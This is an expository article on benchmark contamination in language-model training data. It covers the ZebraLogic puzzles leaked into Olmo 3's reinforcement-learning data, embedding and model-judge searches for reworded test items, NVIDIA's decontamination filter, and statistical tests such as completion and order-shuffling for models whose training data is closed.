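Researchers can properly check the decontamination of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 because the team described its filters and published the filtered data. The paper *Olmo 3* describes separate filters for two parts of training.

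The team used the search tool decon on data for midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training, and on the data that taught the model to handle long documents. They tried to remove every part of every benchmark in their evaluation suite, including the training portions. The first version missed SQuAD 2 because of a preprocessing problem. It also handled DROP incorrectly because DROP's short questions come with long passages. The team fixed both problems by scoring questions, answers and passages separately.

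The tool found complete validation or test sets, some inserted into fixed templates, in existing collections. The team concentrated on the later stages of training because other studies suggest that models memorise most strongly near the end. The claim therefore doesn't cover the main pretraining corpus, which is much larger.

For post-training, the team compared 8-grams and removed any training example that contained at least half of a test item's 8-grams. According to the report, this covered all three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training (in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses) and reinforcement learning. To avoid false matches, the team exempted generic phrases, which it chose for each benchmark by reading the matches. It also exempted n-grams made up mostly of single-character tokens, such as mathematical symbols.

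### The ZebraLogic duplicates

The Olmo team reports results on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles solved by using clues to fill in a grid. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) noticed complete ZebraLogic puzzles while searching Olmo 3's training data for reworded test items. The puzzles were in the reinforcement learning data for the Instruct models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning first.

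For each puzzle, the researchers found the ten most similar training texts and checked whether any was an exact duplicate. At least 49.5% of the test set, or about 495 puzzles, had one. The true number may be higher, since this method would miss any copy outside the ten closest texts.

For ZebraLogic as a whole, 49.5% is the figure to use, although the same appendix also lists 70% as the share of problems and solutions with exact duplicates in the data. The details show that at least 70% of puzzles with grids of 4 × 4 or more had an exact duplicate, so the smaller ones must have had a much lower rate. The 70% figure for the full benchmark is probably left over from another version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), which gives that rate for the whole test set.

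These duplicates were in a reinforcement-learning dataset of about 169,000 prompts. The whole dataset takes up 483 megabytes, so anyone with a laptop could have searched it for the puzzles.

### How the puzzles could have passed the filter

An exact copy of a test item contains all of its 8-grams, so the rule in *Olmo 3* should have caught every one of these puzzles. Neither the report's account of the filter nor Spiesberger and colleagues explain why it didn't, but the report does contain a few clues.

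The filter may never have run on the final reinforcement-learning data. The report says the filter covered all three stages, and repeats this in its section on preference data. But its description of how the reinforcement-learning data was prepared goes from collecting prompts to removing easy ones to mixing the sources, with no mention of decontamination. Any prompts added late could have bypassed a filter that had worked properly on everything else.

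The exemptions could also be responsible. Logic puzzles of this kind share much of their standard wording, and the fine-tuning data for the Instruct models includes about 160,000 logic puzzles. Without an exemption for that wording, the filter might have deleted thousands of harmless puzzles. If the exemption was too broad, the filter could have missed real copies. More simply, the filter's copy of ZebraLogic may have been missing or in the wrong format, as happened with SQuAD 2 in the first version of the midtraining filter.

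The report's list of sources doesn't show where the puzzles came from. It has ten sources for the Instruct models' reinforcement learning, covering instructions, mathematics, code and general chat. Their sizes add up exactly to the stated total of 171,950 prompts, and none is described as a puzzle collection. Either one of these sources contained the puzzles, or the table doesn't fully match the published data. According to a footnote, the team had tried rewarding puzzle solving and had not found it useful, so the developers had at least worked with puzzle data.

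The team also checked its decontamination by training the base model, before any post-training, with rewards assigned at random. Earlier research had found that such training can bring out memorised answers and raise scores on a contaminated benchmark. Olmo 3's scores did not rise, which the team took as evidence that its decontamination had worked. The result is reassuring about the base model, but the check could not detect the ZebraLogic puzzles because they entered at a later stage.

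### What happened to the score

The smaller Instruct model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 18.0% on ZebraLogic after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after preference training and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic duplicates in the preference data, so they attribute the first increase to better reasoning in general. They think the second increase, of 4.5 points, is likely due to training on the test puzzles.

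The 4.5-point gain on ZebraLogic is too large to be chance, since the Olmo team found that repeated runs of this benchmark typically differ by only about half a point. But it could have happened without any duplicates. Reinforcement learning also raised the same model's score by 6.1 points on OMEGA, a mathematics test (from 22.8% to 28.9%), and by 1.9 points on BigBenchHard (from 69.3% to 71.2%), and the ZebraLogic gain lies between the two.

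The model did not memorise all the leaked puzzles. It solved about 329 of the 1,000, so even if all of those were leaked, it failed at least a third of the 495 leaked puzzles. Reinforcement learning may help explain this. The model writes its own attempts, and a program rewards those that match the stored answer. The model never receives that answer, so it can learn from a puzzle only if it sometimes solves it.

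A better test would compare the gains on leaked puzzles with those on the others at each grid size, because larger puzzles are harder. Neither paper reports this comparison. The larger, 32-billion-parameter Instruct model also improved during reinforcement learning, from 51.1% to 61.7%. The report describes this stage for both sizes together, so the larger model may have trained on the same puzzles, but Spiesberger and colleagues discuss only the smaller one.

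They write that the Olmo team has since fixed the error, but they don't say how. Removing the puzzles from the published dataset would protect developers who use it later, but would not change a model already trained on them. To report a clean score for that model, the team would have to repeat the reinforcement learning or test the model on puzzles outside the leaked set.

### Whether open projects only look worse

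Spiesberger and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated. They could find the puzzles only because the Allen Institute had published its training data, and they argue that counting the discovery against Olmo would give other developers a reason to keep their data secret.

The comparison table in *Olmo 3* gives Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL 8B, a model of similar size, a ZebraLogic score of 64.3%, nearly twice Olmo's 32.9%. Outsiders can't search that model's training data to check whether it contains the same puzzles. Developers that keep their data private have also found test items in it when they looked, as Anthropic did with AIME and NVIDIA did with MATH-500. The Soofi S developers, like the Olmo team, learned of their mistake because outsiders could read what they had published.

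But we can't conclude from this argument that closed models are equally contaminated. A company might filter much less carefully than the Allen Institute, or more carefully, and we can't find out which by searching Olmo's data. The argument also doesn't make Olmo's own ZebraLogic score reliable. A sensible reader of a comparison table treats Olmo's contamination as known and the closed models' as unknown, rather than as zero.

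A program can generate new ZebraLogic puzzles, so researchers could compare open and closed models more fairly on a set that none of them had seen. If the new puzzles were as difficult as the old ones, a large drop from a model's published score would suggest that seeing the old puzzles had helped it.

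## Finding paraphrases and equivalent problems with embeddings and model judges

An exact search can find the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data, but it would miss them if someone had reworded the clues. To find reworded copies, researchers compare texts by meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a program finds the training texts whose embeddings are closest to that of each test item. A language model then judges whether any of those texts poses the same problem.

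### How the search works

The program first computes an embedding for every test item and every training text. It usually splits long documents into pieces before embedding them, because the embedding of a whole page mixes all its topics and can hide one short question.

It then measures how close each test item is to each training text. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, each with n numbers, it is:

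cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The numerator is large when the two embeddings have large numbers in the same places. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their overall size, so only their direction matters. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but if they had two, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (6, 8) would have a similarity of 1.

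For each test item, the program keeps only the most similar training texts for the judge to check. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data, they had about 350 million training texts and 468 Codeforces problems, or about 164 billion pairs, far too many for the judge to check. Keeping 100 candidates per problem from each of five datasets left at most 234,000 pairs. But the judge never checks a duplicate that the first step ranked too low.

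Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues introduced this combination as a decontamination tool in their 2023 paper *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, using GPT-4 as the judge.

### Why a similarity threshold is not enough

Deleting every training text above a fixed similarity, without a judge, would take less compute but make mistakes. Different problems on the same topic also score high, and how high depends on the topic. Yang and colleagues compared MMLU questions with others from the same subject. A threshold of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but would miss many reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many algebra questions that were not copies.

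They also tested several methods on pairs of MMLU questions. Half of the pairs matched an original with its reworded version, and the other half were random. With a threshold of 0.5, one embedding model recognised nearly all the reworded algebra and sociology questions. When the questions were in Chinese, judging by its scores, it found about ten of the 100 algebra copies, one sociology copy and no history copies. A multilingual model did well on the Chinese questions but found only about six of the 100 history questions reworded in English.

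The GPT-4 judge had an F1 score of at least 0.94 on every group, where F1 combines misses and false alarms and 1 is perfect. The test was easier than real use, though, because random pairs are much easier to reject than the close candidates a judge is normally given.

Real training data shows the same problem with thresholds. In Olmo 3's data, Spiesberger and colleagues found almost no duplicates below a similarity of 0.35, but duplicates became sharply more common between 0.4 and 0.7. Even above 0.8, only 60% to 85% of pairs were duplicates. A filter that deleted everything above 0.8 would remove many harmless texts and still leave the duplicates that scored lower.

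### Copies that slip past string filters

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 reword test items to show that string matching was too weak, and had it try again whenever a detector still recognised the result. In a GSM8K problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, the rewording changed "lay" to "produce" and kept the numbers the same. For HumanEval, they changed names, coding style and implementation, or translated the Python solutions into languages such as C and JavaScript.

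A 10-gram search found none of the reworded or translated items, which was almost guaranteed because the procedure was designed to discard versions that a detector could find. The results of training models on these items are more informative. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU after training on reworded questions and options, and to 80.9% after training on Chinese translations. On GSM8K it rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. CodeLlama, a coding model of the same size, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval after training on reworded Python, but only to 48.2% after training on the C versions.

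These are extreme conditions. For MMLU, the models trained only on the reworded test set, for 16 passes, which no developer would do by accident. The experiment shows that a model can learn the answers from copies that an n-gram filter misses, but it doesn't show how much a model would learn from a few copies in a large corpus.

The researchers then ran their tool on public training sets. It flagged reworded versions of 31 of the 164 HumanEval problems (18.9%) in a 4-gigabyte sample of the Stack, a large collection of public code. It also flagged 26 (15.9%) in a sample of StarCoder's training data and 14 (8.5%) in a sample of RedPajama. Since these were samples, the full datasets probably contain more.

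Some of the matches came from sources that seemed unlikely to contain copied test problems. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions written by an OpenAI model, had versions of 21 HumanEval problems, including one about summing all numbers from 1 to n. The test and training portions of the MATH benchmark also overlap. For example, both include the problem of counting the three-digit positive integers divisible by 11, though the test version is worded as multiples of 11. The tool found 79 such test problems, or 1.6%, so a developer who trains only on the permitted portion still trains on versions of some test problems.

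### Comparing the structure of programs

For code, researchers can also compare solutions instead of problem statements. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched the Pile and the Stack for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. They slid a window over the training code one character at a time and scored each stretch by its edit distance from the reference solution, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other.

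The researchers used Dolos, a tool that teachers use to catch plagiarism, to compare each solution with its 500 closest matches. Dolos converts each program into a syntax tree, which represents its structure without the programmer's choice of names and spacing, and compares the trees. The researchers kept the higher of the two scores, each out of 100.

Each method can catch near-copies that the other scores lower. One near-copy in the Stack scored 91 on characters but 0 on structure because it had been commented out, so a computer would ignore it. An MBPP solution that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different scored 79 on characters and 93 on structure against a function with other names.

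This search found 12.2% of HumanEval and 3.6% of MBPP solutions in the Pile, counting only perfect matches on either measure. In the Stack, it found 18.9% of HumanEval solutions and 20.8% of MBPP solutions. The Stack's developers had already run a string-matching filter for both benchmarks, so those matches had survived decontamination. The true figures for the Stack may be higher, because the researchers searched only about 60 gigabytes of its Python code. They estimated that searching all of it for MBPP alone would take 520,000 processor hours.

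Both this study and Yang's found 18.9% of HumanEval in the Stack, but they used different samples and different definitions of a match, so they may not have found the same problems.

A perfect structural match also isn't proof of copying, because short functions often have only a few natural forms. The function that resembled the MBPP solution was a check on a graph, and its author had probably never seen MBPP. Still, such matches seem to help models. StarCoderBase, which had trained on the Stack, did better on MBPP problems with a match there than on the rest. Two model families trained on the Pile generally did worse on those problems than on the rest, so the problems were probably not just easier.

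### The search of Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a much larger search. They embedded a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the post-training data for its Instruct models, about 260 gigabytes in total. This took two days on eight high-end graphics chips. They looked for duplicates of problems from four benchmarks: MBPP, Codeforces, ZebraLogic and MuSR, a set of murder mysteries solvable by reasoning.

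For each MBPP and Codeforces item, they took the 100 closest texts in each of the five datasets. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge the pairs and the larger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the flagged ones. A training text counted as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. This included harder problems that contain the test item as a special case.

Every MBPP item and 75.9% of the Codeforces problems had at least one semantic duplicate, while MuSR had none. The closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the Codeforces problems, so a search that checked only that text, as Yang's did for some datasets, would have missed most of the problems that had duplicates.

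The researchers checked the judge against 190 hand-labelled pairs. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same problem. When the training problem was a broader version of the test problem, it missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates in any category. The researchers call their prevalence figures lower bounds because the judge missed some pairs and they searched only 1% of the pretraining data.

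However, false alarms raise the figures, and even a low error rate matters when the judge reads up to 500 candidates per item. This hardly affects the conclusion for MBPP, where the judge accepted about 40% of a random sample of highly similar texts, far more than false alarms could explain. The Codeforces result is less certain. The search confirmed only 1,150 of as many as 234,000 pairs, or about 0.5%, so a false-alarm rate of a few tenths of a percent could account for a large part of them. A hand check with a few dozen non-duplicate Codeforces pairs cannot rule out such a rate. The second judge probably removed many errors, but 75.9% could still be too high as well as too low.

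### What published filters did with these pairs

The researchers rebuilt several developers' decontamination filters and ran them on the confirmed pairs. The last row also includes standard methods that no developer in the table used.

| Filter | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
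| Claude Opus 4.5's three filters | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The filters could have worked as designed and still produced these results, because they search for shared strings and most of the pairs have few. The test was also harder than usual because the Olmo team had already filtered much of this data, which should have removed the easiest matches. The team's own filter still removed 5.83% of the Codeforces pairs, perhaps because the team had never run it on the main pretraining corpus. A developer who promised only to remove n-gram matches could have kept that promise and still left nearly all these pairs in the data.

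The test does show that an n-gram search that finds no matches is weak evidence that reworded problems are absent. The methods also missed some pairs they should have caught. About 15% of the Codeforces pairs were nearly word-for-word restatements, but all the methods together removed less than 11% of the pairs, so some of those restatements must have got past all of them.

Developers rarely describe anything stronger than string matching. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model reports, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and found that every method the reports described matched strings. Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentions a semantic method but doesn't explain it.

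Cost is one likely reason, and a smaller judge would reduce it. The researchers trained an open model with 20 billion parameters to imitate their judge on Codeforces. It flagged 84% of the pairs that the original judge had labeled duplicates, and 97% of the pairs it flagged had that label.

### Whether a common exercise counts as contamination

Item 297 of MBPP asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into one plain list. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does this by calling itself on each inner list, while MBPP's reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists. The two programs share almost no text, but a model that has learned the one in the training data can solve the MBPP problem.

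One argument for calling this contamination is that a score is supposed to predict success on unseen problems. If a model has trained on the same task with a working solution, its success on that item is no evidence that it can solve unseen ones, even if whoever wrote the training text had never heard of MBPP. In the study's finetuning experiments, training on texts that were merely similar didn't have the same effect, so this argument doesn't apply to all training on the subject.

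The opposing argument is that every programmer should know how to flatten a list. MBPP consists of short problems that a beginner can solve, and ordinary tutorials and code cover most of them. Deleting every equivalent text would remove much of the introductory programming material and make the model worse. On this view, a 100% match rate reflects how ordinary MBPP's problems are more than the quality of the Olmo team's filter. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a related objection to their whole project, that developers may reasonably want to cover every common task in training. They accept this objection but reply that developers should then say openly that the test is no longer separate from the training data.

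Both sides would probably agree about a good share of the pairs. The researchers had a language model sort all the confirmed Codeforces pairs and a sample of the MBPP pairs by how the training text differed from the test item.

| Relation of the training text to the test item | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
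| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| In another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| The reverse of the same question | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The first four rows are restatements, which make up 27% of the Codeforces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. The dispute is mostly about the rest. In one MBPP problem, the solver must find, roughly, the stretch of a binary string where zeros most outnumber ones. The judge matched it to the classic problem of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The same algorithm solves both, but the solver first has to notice that each zero can count as +1 and each one as −1, so a model that has seen the classic problem has arguably not seen this one.

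Yang and colleagues found a similar borderline case in GSM8K, where a training problem and a test problem are the same question about a family's ages with different names and numbers. They worry that a model trained on such pairs will memorise the pattern of the solution, but leave open whether this is contamination.

Finding a list-flattening function in the training data is poor evidence that a developer filtered carelessly, because anyone might have written it. But it does limit what a high MBPP score means, since the model may be able to write familiar functions and not unfamiliar ones. A match with a Codeforces problem is stronger evidence, because contest authors try to write new problems. One of these problems, about two players eating cakes, appears in the post-training data with the same players, rules and input limits. That text almost certainly derives from the original, and a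 developer who wanted to report a Codeforces score should have removed it.

Even a clear restatement of a problem may not teach the solution. For MBPP, the judge was told to compare the tasks and ignore any code, and it accepted a C function that calculates the volume of a sphere starting with 4/3. In C, dividing those whole numbers gives 1, so the function returns the wrong volume. The training text for the cake game comes with a program in which the second player picks moves that help the first player when it should be blocking them. A count of matching problems therefore overstates how many correct solutions the model was trained on.

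### A filter built for reworded items

NVIDIA used a filter of this kind on the post-training data for its 2026 models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes four stages:

1. **Normalisation.** The program reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips out standard wording that recurs across the dataset.
2. **Candidate retrieval.** It compares the sample with every benchmark question by shared 8- and 13-grams and by cosine similarity between 512-byte pieces of text. For each question it keeps the 20 samples with the best combined score and the top two on each measure.
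3. **Verification.** Claude Opus 4.6 judges each candidate with a similarity of at least 0.75 or an n-gram overlap of at least 0.5. It labels the relation between the two texts and rates the unfair advantage from 0 to 4.
4. **Removal.** The program deletes a sample if the judge gives any of its pairs a contaminating label and a rating of 3 or 4.

The labels settle part of the dispute over definitions. A problem counts as contamination if it uses the same method and differs only in surface details or numbers, but not if it shares only a topic or format. The GSM8K problems about ages could therefore qualify. The rating lets the judge keep some problems with contaminating labels if the advantage seems small.

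The filter caught samples that a string search would miss. Several MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese, and some of these had been changed to ask for the sum of the answer's numerator and denominator. Other samples contained an answer from Humanity's Last Exam as an intermediate step in a different problem.

NVIDIA measured the misses by altering questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond in 13 ways, mostly at four strengths, and mixing them with unaltered questions from similar benchmarks. The judge flagged 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions. It wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions. At thresholds strict enough to avoid false alarms, embedding similarity alone found 61.2% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 47.4% of the altered GPQA questions. N-gram overlap alone found 26.3% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions.

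The success rate varied widely with the type of change. The table gives the share of altered questions that at least one of the three methods found.

| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Made more abstract | 73.6% | 65.0% |
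| Random words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

NVIDIA considers these rates conservative because some of the most heavily altered questions no longer resembled the originals. The missed translations of GPQA questions are more worrying, since Soofi S trained on such translations.

The filter also checks only the problem statement, so it would miss a solution that appears without its question. Its 30 benchmarks do not include MBPP, HumanEval or LiveCodeBench, although NVIDIA reports scores on all three. Nobody has yet shown how much ordinary programming material this rule would delete.

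The limit on candidates may cause more misses than the judge does. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the 9,702 altered versions in the test come to 49 per question. A filter that considers at most 24 candidates per question could have found no more than half of them. The test apparently ran without that limit, so it measured the judge and not the whole filter. On the real data, the filter removed about 11 samples for each question it matched, so some popular questions may well have reached the limit and still have copies in the data. NVIDIA could check by running the filter again on the cleaned data. If the second run removed many more samples for the same questions, the limit had caused the first run to miss them.

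## Testing a model whose training data is closed

All the searches described so far need the training data, which the developers of most widely used models keep private. Outsiders can still test the model itself. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training texts, so the model should assign a higher probability to a test item that appeared several times in its training data than to a similar item that did not appear. A suspicious answer, such as the one in Claude Opus 4.5's AIME transcript, is a single observation. More systematic tests cover a whole benchmark and compare the results with what an uncontaminated model would produce.

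Some of these tests need only the text the model writes, so anyone can run them on a commercial chatbot. Others need the probability of each token, which is easy to get from a model with downloadable weights but unavailable from many commercial services.

### Completing a test item from its first part

In a completion test, the researcher gives the model the opening of a test item and checks whether it writes the rest. The model always picks the most probable next token, so its output isn't random. An item usually counts as completed only if every word matches.

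A match is stronger evidence that the model has seen the test if the missing text is hard to guess. Many competition problems end with a stock request to find m + n, which a model can supply without having seen the problem. For multiple-choice tests, Deng and colleagues describe a variant in which the researcher hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to fill it in. Even a model that can answer the question can rarely work out which wrong options its author chose.

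A failed completion is much weaker evidence. The model may have trained on a paraphrase or a translation, or it may have learned an item's answer without its exact wording.

### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models (2024) are a good case for comparing a developer's filter with a test of the finished model. Alibaba filtered the data for the preceding Qwen2 models with a 13-gram and subsequence rule, which should remove any page that reproduces a whole test problem. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) says that Alibaba deliberately trained Qwen2.5 on the training portion of GSM8K but left out questions that overlapped heavily with the test portion.

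In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran completion tests on Qwen2.5 with six sets of mathematics problems. They showed the model the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly. They ran the same test on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar size. The table gives the percentage of problems completed.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 40% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 80% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% shown |
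|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| AMC (school competition) | 83 | 55.4 | 42.2 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273 of the 500 MATH-500 problems word for word. In one example, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B received only the opening of a question about positive integers greater than 1. It supplied the rest, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved the problem correctly. Llama continued the same opening with a different problem, about divisors.

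The Llama results show how many endings a model can guess. Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems when it saw 80% of each, so short endings are often predictable, but only 3.8% when it saw 60%. Qwen completed none of the problems from 2025, which appeared after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5, when it saw 60% of the text. MinervaMath dates from 2022, and Qwen completed only one of its problems, so a benchmark's age alone doesn't explain the pattern.

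Wu and colleagues also counted how often the model gave the right answer after seeing only part of the problem. With 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly, down from 72.2% with complete problems. The version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had trained to follow instructions fell much further, from 43.6% to 15.0%. The version without that training is a misleading comparison, because under the same conditions as Qwen it answered only 1.6% of complete problems and 2.4% of truncated ones. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave four correct answers out of 30 whether it saw the whole problem or the first 40%.

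These results are hard to explain unless Qwen2.5's training data contained many of the MATH-500 problems or close copies of them. Wu and colleagues suggest that the problems came from public web pages and code repositories that print them with their solutions, since many of Qwen's answers to truncated problems included a coherent derivation. But they could not search the training data, so they could not tell whether Alibaba's filter had failed to run, had skipped some of the data or had missed edited copies.

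### Completions that survive a filter

A model may recite a benchmark even if its developer filtered the training data for it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by filtering the data themselves and training the model again.

The researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of these 50-token sequences. The researchers deleted the sequences from the training data and trained a new model of each size from scratch.

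When the researchers deleted only exact 50-token matches, the new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences. They then tried stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a shorter n-gram with one of the sequences. Even after they deleted every stretch that shared a run of five tokens with a sequence, about 1% of the completions remained. That filter also removed about 31% of the training data, so no developer would use it.

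The researchers took a random sample of the surviving sequences, searched the original training data for similar texts, and found near-duplicates of every one. Many of the sequences came from page templates. A genealogy site, for example, repeats the same questions about origin and coat of arms for each family. A model trained on the pages for other surnames can produce a deleted page because the surname is in the prompt. With the strictest filter, most surviving sequences were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

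In another experiment, Liu and colleagues showed that someone could exploit this. They chose texts of about 1,000 characters that were too new for the models to have seen and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. One method replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, which left almost no long run intact. After training on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original word for word. A dishonest developer could therefore train on a benchmark and still report that an n-gram search had found nothing.

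Alibaba may therefore have run its filter exactly as described and still have produced a model that completes MATH-500 problems. But the experiments don't rule out contamination in Qwen2.5. In every case Liu and colleagues checked, the model had trained on text very close to what was deleted, and a reworded copy of a test problem can also raise a score. A completion is good evidence that a model has learned from some version of a test item, but we can't infer much from it about what the developer did to prevent this.

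The 40% figure also overstates the problem for most real filters. It comes from deleting exact 50-token matches, and a 13-gram rule is much stricter. Many of the surviving sequences were standard web-page text, which is more repetitive than a mathematics problem with its own numbers. But larger models were generally better at reconstructing a text from damaged copies, so the largest current models might complete more sequences after filtering than these small ones did.

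### How later training hides memorised items

Post-training can make a completion test miss contamination. Wu and colleagues tested both the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which had only been pretrained, and the finished model built from it. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the 14-billion-parameter base model completed 43.6% of the problems and the finished model completed 7.4%. On AIME 2024, the rate fell from 33.3% to zero. Both models had gone through the same pretraining, so testing only the finished model would have missed most of the evidence of contamination.

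The prompt format also affects the result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, but only 20.2% when Wu and colleagues put them into Qwen's standard chat format. Commercial services usually offer only a finished model behind a chat format, so a failed completion there is very weak evidence that the problem was absent from the training data.

Test items that enter during reinforcement learning may be even harder to detect. This training adjusts the probabilities of the tokens in the model's own answers but not in the problem, so a model could improve on a problem through practice without learning to recite it. For this reason, a completion test would probably have missed the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data.

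Reinforcement learning can also test for contamination. Wu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random, and its MATH-500 score still rose clearly, while Llama's did not. They then generated new arithmetic problems of five or ten steps, and on these only rewarding correct answers produced steady gains. They concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve MATH-500 answers it had already memorised. The Olmo team's check with random rewards relied on the same idea.

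The evidence for this test is weaker than for completion. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 in the chat format and 72.2% without it, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format. Long calculations with decimal answers also differ greatly from MATH-500 problems. New competition problems of similar difficulty would have made a better comparison, because the model could not have memorised their answers.

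### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

A benchmark file lists its items in a fixed order, and a model trained on the whole file may learn that order. For example, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued from one HumanEval problem to the next four. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) based a statistical test on this effect in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

The researcher joins all the items into one long text in their published order and records the probability that the model assigns to it. The researcher then shuffles the items many times and records the probability of each shuffled version. If the model has never seen the file, and the published order is itself random, that order should be no more probable than any other. The p-value measures how unusual the published order is:

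p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

Here m is the number of shuffled versions, and k is the number of those to which the model assigns a higher probability than to the published order. With 99 shuffles and none more probable, p is 1/100. A model that was not trained on the file would give a result this extreme 1% of the time, which is not the same as a 99% chance that the model is contaminated.

Getting a very small p-value would take an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version. It divides the items into groups, for example 50 groups of 20, and shuffles only within each group. For each group, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. If the model has never seen the file, these differences should average about zero, and a standard t-test shows whether their average is too large to be explained by chance.

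The researchers checked the method by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten test sets of 500 to 1,533 items each. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, with p-values of about 2 in 100 billion or less, but none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, reliable detection required about four copies.

Even with enough copies, the test works only if the model saw many of the items together in their published order. It would miss a benchmark spread across hundreds of forum pages, or one that a developer had shuffled into a fine-tuning set. Oren and colleagues tested four well-known models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy. If none of the models were contaminated, about 30 tests would still have roughly a 3% chance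 of producing at least one p-value that small, so the researchers are right to treat the result with caution.

A positive result is valid only if the published order is random, which outsiders often can't confirm. The method flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 test files on two models that could not have seen them. One was older than MMLU, and the other had trained only on biomedical papers. The creators of those files may have grouped similar questions together, which would make the published order more predictable for any model.

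The same problem may affect *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which reports that the ordering test flagged every open model it covered except the base version of Google's Gemma. One of the flagged datasets was XQuAD, a multilingual reading test in which several questions in a row are about the same passage. Shuffling separates those questions, so even a model that never saw the dataset might assign a higher probability to the published order. Running the test on a model older than the dataset would show whether this was the cause. Benchmark creators can avoid the problem by shuffling their items before publication and saying so, as Oren and colleagues recommend.

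### Measuring whether examples help

Zawalski and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, proposed CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), a test that doesn't depend on the order of the items. It uses the fact that a model usually predicts an unfamiliar kind of text better after seeing an example. If the model has already learned the benchmark, seeing another item from it helps little, and the extra text can disrupt its recall of a memorised sequence.

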